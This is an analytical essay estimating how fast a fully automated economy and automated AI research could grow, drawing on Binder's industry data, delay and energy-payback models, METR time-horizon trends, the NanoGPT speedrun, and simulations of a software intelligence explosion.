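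Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* fills in both gaps using 2017 US data on 398 industries and about $34 trillion of equipment, buildings and public infrastructure. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. He starts with free labour and then adds one cost at a time. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates.

| Costs included so far | Emergency shifts | No idle hours |
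|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment only | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled equipment needs in mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With emergency shifts, plants run day and night as in wartime but stop for maintenance. The last column assumes every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, a theoretical maximum. Before subtracting consumption, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years with emergency shifts and in 9 months with no idle hours.

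Robots and computing reduce growth only slightly because they are cheap compared with the workers they replace. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour almost around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. He also assumes one AI server replaces about 130 workers. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate with emergency shifts falls from 0.79 to 0.46. A tenfold increase may still be too mild a test for computing, because plausible estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000.

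Metals don't slow growth much either. Copper is the hardest to supply, because its ore would contain only about 0.15 percent copper by the time the economy was ten times its present size. Mines would then need roughly three times as much equipment per tonne, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

Fuel is a bigger problem, and the figures in the table probably understate it. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that if the economy ran entirely on electricity, the growth rate before delays would fall from 0.70 to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. Binder accepts that doubling would then take closer to two years than one. The 1.2-year figure therefore applies to an economy that still burns a lot of fuel.

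The last row of the table assumes that a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. Binder also gives a simpler case, in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, capture this in a short formula:

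growth rate = s × A − d

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that the economy reinvests, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If A is 1, s is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the number of machines grows by 40% per year. If s falls to 0.1, the number doesn't grow.

The results don't seem to be specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser data and today's working hours. The rates ranged from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable. The US rate by the same method was 0.54.

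### How delay slows growth

Equipment produces nothing while builders are installing it, and this waiting costs more the faster the economy grows. Let K(t) be the amount of working equipment at time t. It produces A × K(t) of new equipment per year, but each new piece takes T years to install. The equipment that starts work today is therefore what the economy produced T years ago:

rate of increase of K(t) = A × K(t − T)

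If equipment grows at a steady rate g, there was less of it T years ago by a factor of e^(−gT). Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

g = A × e^(−gT)

The unknown g appears on both sides of the equation, but a computer can easily solve it by trial and error. The table shows the results when T is half a year.

| New equipment per unit of equipment per year (A) | Growth rate without delay | Growth rate with half-year delay | Doubling time with delay |
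|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 10 | 10 | 2.65 | 3 months |
| 20 | 20 | 3.49 | 2.4 months |
| 100 | 100 | 5.72 | 1.5 months |

Equipment that is ten times as productive raises the growth rate, g, less than fourfold. g has no absolute maximum, but each further gain takes a much larger improvement in productivity, A.

Better equipment raises growth more than quicker building does when an economy is growing slowly, but the reverse is true when it is growing fast. When A is 1, doubling A raises growth from 0.70 to 1.13, while halving the delay raises it to 0.82. When A is 10, doubling A raises growth from 2.65 to 3.49, while halving the delay raises it to 3.83.

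The delay in the formula is shorter than the full construction time because builders use up materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, the average delay is about six months, which is what Binder assumes for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so robots working day and night could probably build faster.

### Getting there from today's economy

Such growth would require a different mix of industries from today's. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent now, and construction makes up almost 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent now.

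In the second part of his series, Binder calculates the fastest route from one mix to the other without reducing anyone's consumption. Economists have proved that the best long-run route usually follows the von Neumann path except for what *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* calls "an initial transient". The transient matters here because it could last for years. Binder tracks energy output because every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years each doubling takes, excluding construction delays.

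| | First doubling | Second | Third | At the von Neumann rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shifts | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Today's working hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With emergency shifts, realistic construction delays lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. Energy grows slowly at first because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. Machinery and metals start small and double within months, so they briefly grow faster than the economy as a whole ever can.

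Past peaks would therefore mislead a forecaster in both directions. With emergency shifts, energy output grows at an average of only 0.29 per year during its first doubling but later sustains about 0.7, so the claim that past peaks cap sustained growth would fail for energy even without new inventions. Someone who extrapolated from machinery's first few months would overestimate its sustained growth.

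Wartime America got a quick start by converting car plants, but Binder finds that reusing existing buildings and equipment would save at most a few months here. Most of the surplus is housing and shops, which can't be used to make steel and which people still need. The amount investors put in at the start matters surprisingly little. In a simplified model, the economy doubles in about five years if they put 13 percent of output into self-reproducing factories. With only 0.1 percent, it still doubles in about twelve years, because the factories' own output soon supplies most of the investment.

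### New and old methods raise the ceiling

The von Neumann rate is a ceiling only for a fixed set of methods. Manufacturers chose today's methods when labour was expensive and money was cheap to borrow. If robots made labour cheap and equipment doubled every year, manufacturers could do without offices, and they would prefer cheap machines that wear out quickly to expensive ones that last for decades. A machine that lasts 30 years would do most of its work after the economy had grown so much that the machine was a negligible part of it.

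In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that such changes, using only existing or older technology, would raise the rate to between 1 and 2 per year, so the economy would double every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing offices and other things that serve human workers, which would bring the rate with emergency shifts to 0.88. His estimates for the other changes depend on guesses, such as how much lighter engineers could make each kind of machine.

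Some of the gain comes from older methods. The free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because manufacturers increasingly replaced workers with machinery, which made each worker more productive but tied up more equipment per unit of output. Binder lets a computer choose the best method for each comparable product from US tables for five different years between 1947 and 2017. With the other improvements, the rate reaches as much as 1.8. Hamburger and colleagues tried the same approach in 1966, and combining all four of their tables raised the yearly growth factor from at most 2.39 to 3.09. They cautioned that this treats a dollar's worth of 1939 bus as being as useful as a dollar's worth of 1947 bus, and Binder faces the same difficulty with most products.

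Small machines might double even faster. One engineer who read Binder's work had estimated that a machine shop with human workers could copy itself in about a year. He calculated that making everything five times smaller and running it day and night would cut this to about five weeks. Shrinking gave the largest single gain because most industrial processes speed up in proportion to the reduction in size. The small machines would then have to build full-sized ones before the economy could make ordinary goods, and he did not estimate how much time that would add.

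### Energy payback

With technology that doesn't exist yet, nobody can look up what each industry would need. Binder therefore turns to energy, which every physical process uses. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, the payback time is ten days. Even if the panels' entire output went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most a tenth of itself per day, and would double in about a week. In general,

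growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Much of their material helps them survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a thin plastic film that lasts one year, with two light-absorbing layers each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film takes about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to build, including the energy for batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

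The factories that make the film and power lines also take energy to build. Including these factories and production delays, Binder calculates that this system doubles every 16 days. Across four designs, with up to twelve days of transport or waiting at each step, the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

Engineers have not yet used perovskite, the light-absorbing material, on a large scale. They have tested one battery ingredient for only hundreds of hours, but the design requires it to work for a year. Reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply, unless engineers found other sources or designs.

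More importantly, the estimate covers only energy. In Binder's 2017 data, free energy would raise the whole economy's growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks advanced technology could speed up mining and smelting too, but he is less sure about robots and chips, whose supply chains are much longer.

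### Robots that get cheaper

Forethought starts with robots and estimates their first doubling time in two ways. One uses data on US manufacturers, whose equipment and buildings are worth about twice the value they add in a year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, or one year or less if AI managers make factories much more productive.

The other estimate is of how soon a $100,000 robot could pay for itself. Working day and night at twice the average human pace, it would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover its cost in five months. Forethought raises this to one or two years because somebody has to build new factories in a hurry, which is expensive. It then lowers the figure to about a year because AI would do the design and management cheaply. The estimate is loose, since the appendix that explains it ends with "a few years" instead.

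*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback calculation and points out that robot numbers could grow even faster than robots pay for themselves, because such high returns would attract outside investment. That could last only while robots made up a small share of the economy. The payback method also values a robot's work at today's human wages. As robots multiplied, the price of that work would fall, and each new robot would take longer to earn back its cost.

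Forethought bases its projection of faster and faster doubling on experience curves, in which costs fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. Costs have halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. Forethought assumes 1 to 5 for robots, and argues that halving the cost of making robots will double their growth rate.

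If robots start out doubling in number once a year and their growth rate doubles after every n doublings, the total time never exceeds 2n years, because each set of n doublings takes half as long as the one before. At the middle value of n = 3, 30 doublings take about six years. Robots reach whatever limit the Earth sets within two years if n is 1, and in almost ten years if n is 5.

The Liberty shipyards of the Second World War learned more slowly than most of this range implies. At a 15 percent saving per doubling, the labour needed halves after about 4.3 doublings. If half the saving came from extra equipment, as Thompson's upper estimate suggests, halving the labour through learning alone takes more than eight doublings. The shipyards also needed a separate supply of new workers to keep growing, but robot production wouldn't, because each batch of robots would add to the workforce.

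The argument that cheaper robots lead to faster growth is weaker because it ignores delay. Halving the cost of a robot is like doubling A in the delay formula. With a half-year delay, that raises the growth rate from 0.70 to 1.13 at first, an increase of about 60 percent. Later, when A goes from 10 to 20, the rate rises by only about 30 percent. For the growth rate to double each time the cost halves, builders would also have to halve the time needed to install new equipment. Forethought acknowledges a related problem, that other equipment might get cheaper more slowly than robots and limit growth.

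### What the calculations leave out

Binder assumes that machines can do every job in production. He writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. Some economists argue that weak links, the few tasks that machines can't do, hold back everything else. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes a recent paper on weak links by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which suggests that AI will make output only 4 percent larger by 2040.

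Binder replies that having a few tasks machines can't do would matter less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers replaced by machines elsewhere could move to that task, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That allows about four doublings, but only if those workers can learn the remaining task. The argument works for sorting parts or fitting cables, but is much weaker for a job that takes ten years of training.

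Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect very capable AI but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. Their forecast is for GDP, which weights goods by price, while Binder counts physical output and avoids converting it to GDP. If machine-made goods became very cheap, the number of machines could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Binder also gives no date for full automation, so both forecasts could be correct.

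His calculation leaves out whether anyone would want so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which would keep demand high for a little over three doublings. Forethought's scenario has 30 doublings, so the owners of the machines would need other reasons to keep expanding, such as military rivalry.

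Governments could also forbid it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) include regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation among nine counterarguments to very fast growth. Binder argues that a ban would have to cover every country, since any country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. But if only one medium-sized country allowed them, its factories would start from a small base, and the world total would grow slowly for years.

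Natural resources would slow growth gradually. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other fixed resources always receive 5 percent of income. Each doubling of machines without new technology then lowers output per machine by about 3 percent. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold expansion, machines would be about 30 percent less productive, so growth might fall only moderately below the von Neumann rate over that span. Growth would keep slowing after that. If technology then improved by 1 percent a year, output growth would eventually settle at about 20 percent a year, a doubling every three and a half years.

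Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He wrote that Binder's work shows such an expansion is possible, but that we learn "very little about its likelihood" from it. American history supports his objection. The free-labour ceiling in 1947 was at least 1.2 per year, more than twice what it is now. Yet US output grew at only 0.17 per year in its best wartime year, about a seventh of that rate, because people did the work and the country consumed most of its output or used it as munitions.

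## Bursts in AI progress and what produced them

Once an AI company has trained a better model, it can soon run copies on the chips it already has, without waiting for factories as Binder's automated economy would. Researchers have also tracked AI progress closely enough to check which bursts lasted.

### How a burst in time horizons became the trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures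 how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) published the first trend in time horizons in March 2025. The best models then had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The team noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Two later updates reported faster growth: METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026).

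| Published | Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | original | about 7 months | 1.2 |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | original | 165 days | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | revised | 131 days | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | original | 109 days | 2.3 |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | revised | 89 days | 2.9 |
| November 2026 | up to late 2026 | longer, more varied | 3.6 months | 2.3 |

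At first, many observers thought the faster growth was slight or temporary. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for the first part of 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

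That slowdown had not happened by November 2026. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the pace that the essay predicted would end. If this pace began in early 2024, it has lasted almost three years. Extending the seven-month doubling from March 2025 gives a time horizon of about 6 hours by November 2026, but public models have reached up to 27 hours.

However, the proposed cap is the growth rate of the fastest burst, and no sustained rate has yet exceeded that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. This is a continuous growth rate of about 4 per year. Over the full year to Opus 4.6, horizons grew from one hour to twelve, a rate of about 2.6, so the sustained rate was roughly two thirds of the peak.

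Much of that jump may have been luck. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After seeing the jump, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The latest figure of 27 hours is close to her January median, although METR measured it on different tasks.

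### How the tasks affect the growth rate

METR's estimate of the trend changed when it changed its tasks, even though the models were mostly the same. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

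METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which makes the newest figures hard to compare with earlier ones. The increase from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to 27 hours a year later is fivefold, not tenfold. The fivefold and tenfold figures would be consistent if the new tasks gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 2.7 hours, just below METR's original interval of 2.8 to 12 hours.

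Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models to see whether every doubling of task length is equally hard. For the models, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

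Fithian's result suggests that the acceleration was, if anything, larger than it looks. Between 2023 and early 2025, the best models' time horizons grew from 3.5 minutes to an hour, the easy part of the scale, and doubled every 5.7 months on average. They then grew from one hour to more than five in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months on the harder part.

The human times are also uncertain, but most errors in them have little effect on the trend. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all time horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) tried several corrections and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent, although a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons. It couldn't test whether METR had given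 the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time because the error would then grow with task length.

Progress may be much slower on work without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's gap widened between June and October, which means its internal time horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark estimates. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that the tenfold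 annual growth on well-specified tasks applies to research as a whole.

### A second measure: the Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so Epoch AI can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Progress on the index is measured in points per year, not as a percentage.

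The index also accelerated, at about the same time as the change in time horizons. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the previous pace of about 8 points a year.

Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again since then. METR estimated that scores on the company's internal version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The forum user dprkay puts the new trend at 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, the same as Epoch AI found for the best models overall.

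It is too early to call this second speed-up a trend. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR also warned that Anthropic's relatively slow earlier progress, or training that suits the benchmarks too closely, might have inflated its estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

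The index and the time horizon are not fully independent, since both rely on tasks that a computer can grade, the kind developers train their models on. Their agreement is good evidence that models improved faster at such tasks after 2024, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids many of these measurement problems. People compete to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019 as fast as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and has to reach the same accuracy in predicting text, so shorter times can come only from better methods and more efficient code.

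The table's times for the first year come from the record list in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's shared code. The autumn 2025 time comes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the latest from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). The growth rate is for training speed.

| Period | Record at start, minutes | Record at end, minutes | Growth rate per year |
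|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to September 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | 1.1 |
| October to December 2024 | 31.4 | 3.57 | 8.6 |
| January to June 2025 | 3.57 | 2.97 | 0.4 |
| July to early October 2025 | 2.97 | 2.33 | about 1.0 |
| October 2025 to early April 2026 | 2.33 | 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Whole period | 45 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

In the best quarter, training speed doubled about once a month. Over the whole period, almost two years, it doubled every four and a half months, which gives a sustained-to-peak ratio of 0.22. The ratio would be much lower if the long window excluded the burst, because speed grew at only about 0.7 per year after December 2024. If the burst had continued until April 2026, training would have taken about four thousandths of a second.

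Contestants progressed so fast in that quarter partly by importing techniques that others had already developed. According to Cunningham and Shetty, a bundle of known techniques cut the time by 32 percent, a more efficient library for attention (the step in which a model relates words to one another) by 30 percent, and an upgrade to the underlying software by 8 percent. In logarithmic terms, these three imports account for almost two fifths of the quarter's gain. The first version of Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, accounts for about a ninth.

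Contestants can import a given technique only once, much as a country can adopt an existing technology only once. By early 2025 they had already imported most of the obvious ones. Many of the improvements in autumn 2025 came from new techniques that nobody had published elsewhere, and progress from these was slower but fairly steady.

### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, who both work at METR, compare AI research to picking apples. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task on its own, is like a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People pick slowly but can reach the whole tree. Let λ be the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples. Then

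apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per million dollars.

| Spending, $ million | Apples left if only agents pick | Apples left if only people pick |
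|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 60% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |

The agents start much faster, but they never get below 60 percent. The best plan in this example is to spend the first $1.8 million on agents and the rest on people. A burst of progress from a new AI model therefore raises the level of technology but doesn't change its later growth rate, until a better model can reach higher branches. Cunningham and Shetty expect the steps to be hard to tell apart in practice, because companies release new models so often.

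The speedrun supports the claim about agents. Contestants credited AI systems with helping on four of the 77 records up to spring 2026. Two of those improvements cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, while the average record cut it by about 4.5 percent. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of the large, easy gains came before agents took part. Better evidence comes from the AI company Prime Intellect, which let agents work on the speedrun by themselves. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. The model predicts their success with known methods, but Cunningham and Shetty mention that its equation leaves out the way a human discovery can create new low apples.

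The model fits the human record less well. Under the model, people working at a steady pace remove a constant fraction of the remaining apples each month, so training speed should grow at a constant rate. Instead the rate fell from 8.6 to 0.4 within months. Nobody recorded how many hours contestants worked, so effort may have varied. But contestants also moved from importing known techniques to inventing new ones, which suggests that people also pick the low apples first. A version of the model in which people took longer to find high apples would match the speedrun better.

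The model also risks being circular. It defines a low apple as one that an agent can reach, so small contributions from agents can't refute it. A stronger test would be to run the same agent twice on the same program. If the model is right, the second run should find much less than the first, while a second person-month of human work should find nearly as much as the first.

### Algorithmic progress outside the contest

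Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for training falls about threefold a year. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the main training stage, such as better prompting and tool use, are equivalent to another threefold reduction each year.

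Other estimates are far from these, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates differ by an order of magnitude. This is partly because they measure different things. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), for instance, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold a year, but the price of using a model depends on chip prices and profit margins as well as algorithms.

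A more basic problem is that the innovations examined in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) explain only a small part of the estimated progress in algorithms. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they took from other papers added less than another tenfold, for a total of under 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

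Most of the missing progress depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats the older LSTM design by a margin that widens as developers use more computing power. With this included, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7,000-fold for the largest models, or 2.2-fold a year. A developer still training small models in 2023 would have gained far less from the same ideas.

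So part of what looks like algorithmic progress results from growth in computing power, and it would stop if that growth stopped. The speedrun's 32-fold rise in speed, in less than two years on fixed hardware, doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that small models improve slowly. The contest began from a design several years old, and it also rewards code that keeps the chips busier without reducing the amount of calculation needed. Some of its discoveries do carry over to large models. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot used Muon to train a trillion-parameter model.

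### What fed the bursts

Computing power explains much of the long-run trend but probably not the acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, a continuous rate of 1.5. Multiplying this by the paper's two threefold annual gains from better methods gives roughly 40-fold annual growth in effective computing power. Hardware accounts for about two fifths of that growth in logarithmic terms. Training compute grew steadily for fifteen years, so it can't by itself explain why progress sped up in 2024. METR also found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration after October 2025.

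Developers can't keep increasing training compute 4.5-fold a year forever. Second Thoughts estimated in spring 2026 that total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months (3.3-fold a year). More recently, the stock of AI chips has grown 2.6-fold a year. If the largest training run kept growing 4.5-fold a year while the stock grew 2.6-fold, the run's share of all AI chips would double every 15 months. If that share were 2 percent today, it would reach 100 percent in about seven years. Developers would probably slow down well before that, since chips used for training can't serve paying customers.

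The number of researchers grows even more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in global research effort at less than 5 percent a year. AI companies have grown faster by hiring from universities and from one another, but moving people between companies doesn't increase the field's total staff.

New training methods are a better explanation for the change in 2024. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* links the change to reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. This method suits coding and mathematics, where computers can grade the answers, and it could easily have raised scores on METR's tasks and Epoch AI's index at the same time.

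Reinforcement learning also offered a large gain that developers could make only once. Suppose a company uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning and raises that share to 50 percent over two years. If its total training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its reinforcement learning compute grows about 1,000-fold over the two years, or more than 30-fold a year. After that, it can grow little faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* reasonably predicted a slowdown for this reason. Either developers haven't yet used up this gain, or another source of progress has replaced it.

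AI assistance is one possible cause. METR estimated that AI might account for about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration, though it lacked decisive evidence and the company's staff disagreed. If that estimate is right, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the pace of progress. Unlike staff or computing power, AI assistance improves whenever the models do, so it might sustain a burst that would otherwise fade. However, METR found that as of October 2026, AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

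## What past peaks imply for forecasts of automated AI research

If AI systems did all of an AI company's research, each improvement in software would let the company run more or better AI researchers on the chips it already owns. Those researchers would find the next improvement sooner. If progress kept accelerating this way without more chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Most forecasting models of this loop depend mainly on a single number.

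### The feedback loop and r

The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Cumulative research effort is all the work researchers have put into the problem so far.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the research workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce is 2^r times as large, so the doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long. Suppose also that the first doubling takes one year, as in the table.

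| r | Workforce growth per doubling of effort | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings | Total gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 1.4 | 11 years | 6-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 5 years | 32-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.3-fold | 0.87 | 3.9 years | 64-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.9 years | 1,024-fold |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly, because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is steady. Progress accelerates for as long as r is above 1, which can't be forever because software must eventually approach some physical limit.

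Estimates of r from past research lie on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The 90 percent intervals for two of these fields extend below 1. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

Using the averages from those three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly a fully automated loop would speed up. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, and each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

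That result depends on both r and how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. Economists usually assume that doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work, but the averages behind the 17 months imply that it makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With r unchanged, a tenfold acceleration would take 23 months if doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, and almost four years if it raised the pace by 40 percent.

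The historical estimates of r may also be biased. Computing power grew quickly in the years they cover, and some innovations help only at large scale, so r could be lower when the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training stage, so the true r could be higher.

### A simulation and its guesses

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, while the company's computing power stays constant.

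Three inputs matter most. The first is how much software progress speeds up as soon as the company deploys these systems, which they put at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is r, which they put at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limit, and they assume it can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient.

Each run draws a value for every input and then doubles software efficiency repeatedly. After each doubling, the simulation adjusts the length of the next one according to r, then lowers r by a fixed amount so that it reaches zero at the limit. Three or more years of progress at recent rates happen within one year in about 60 percent of runs, and ten or more years in about 20 percent. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year would require a new paradigm, because software would have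 to become about 10^30 times as efficient.

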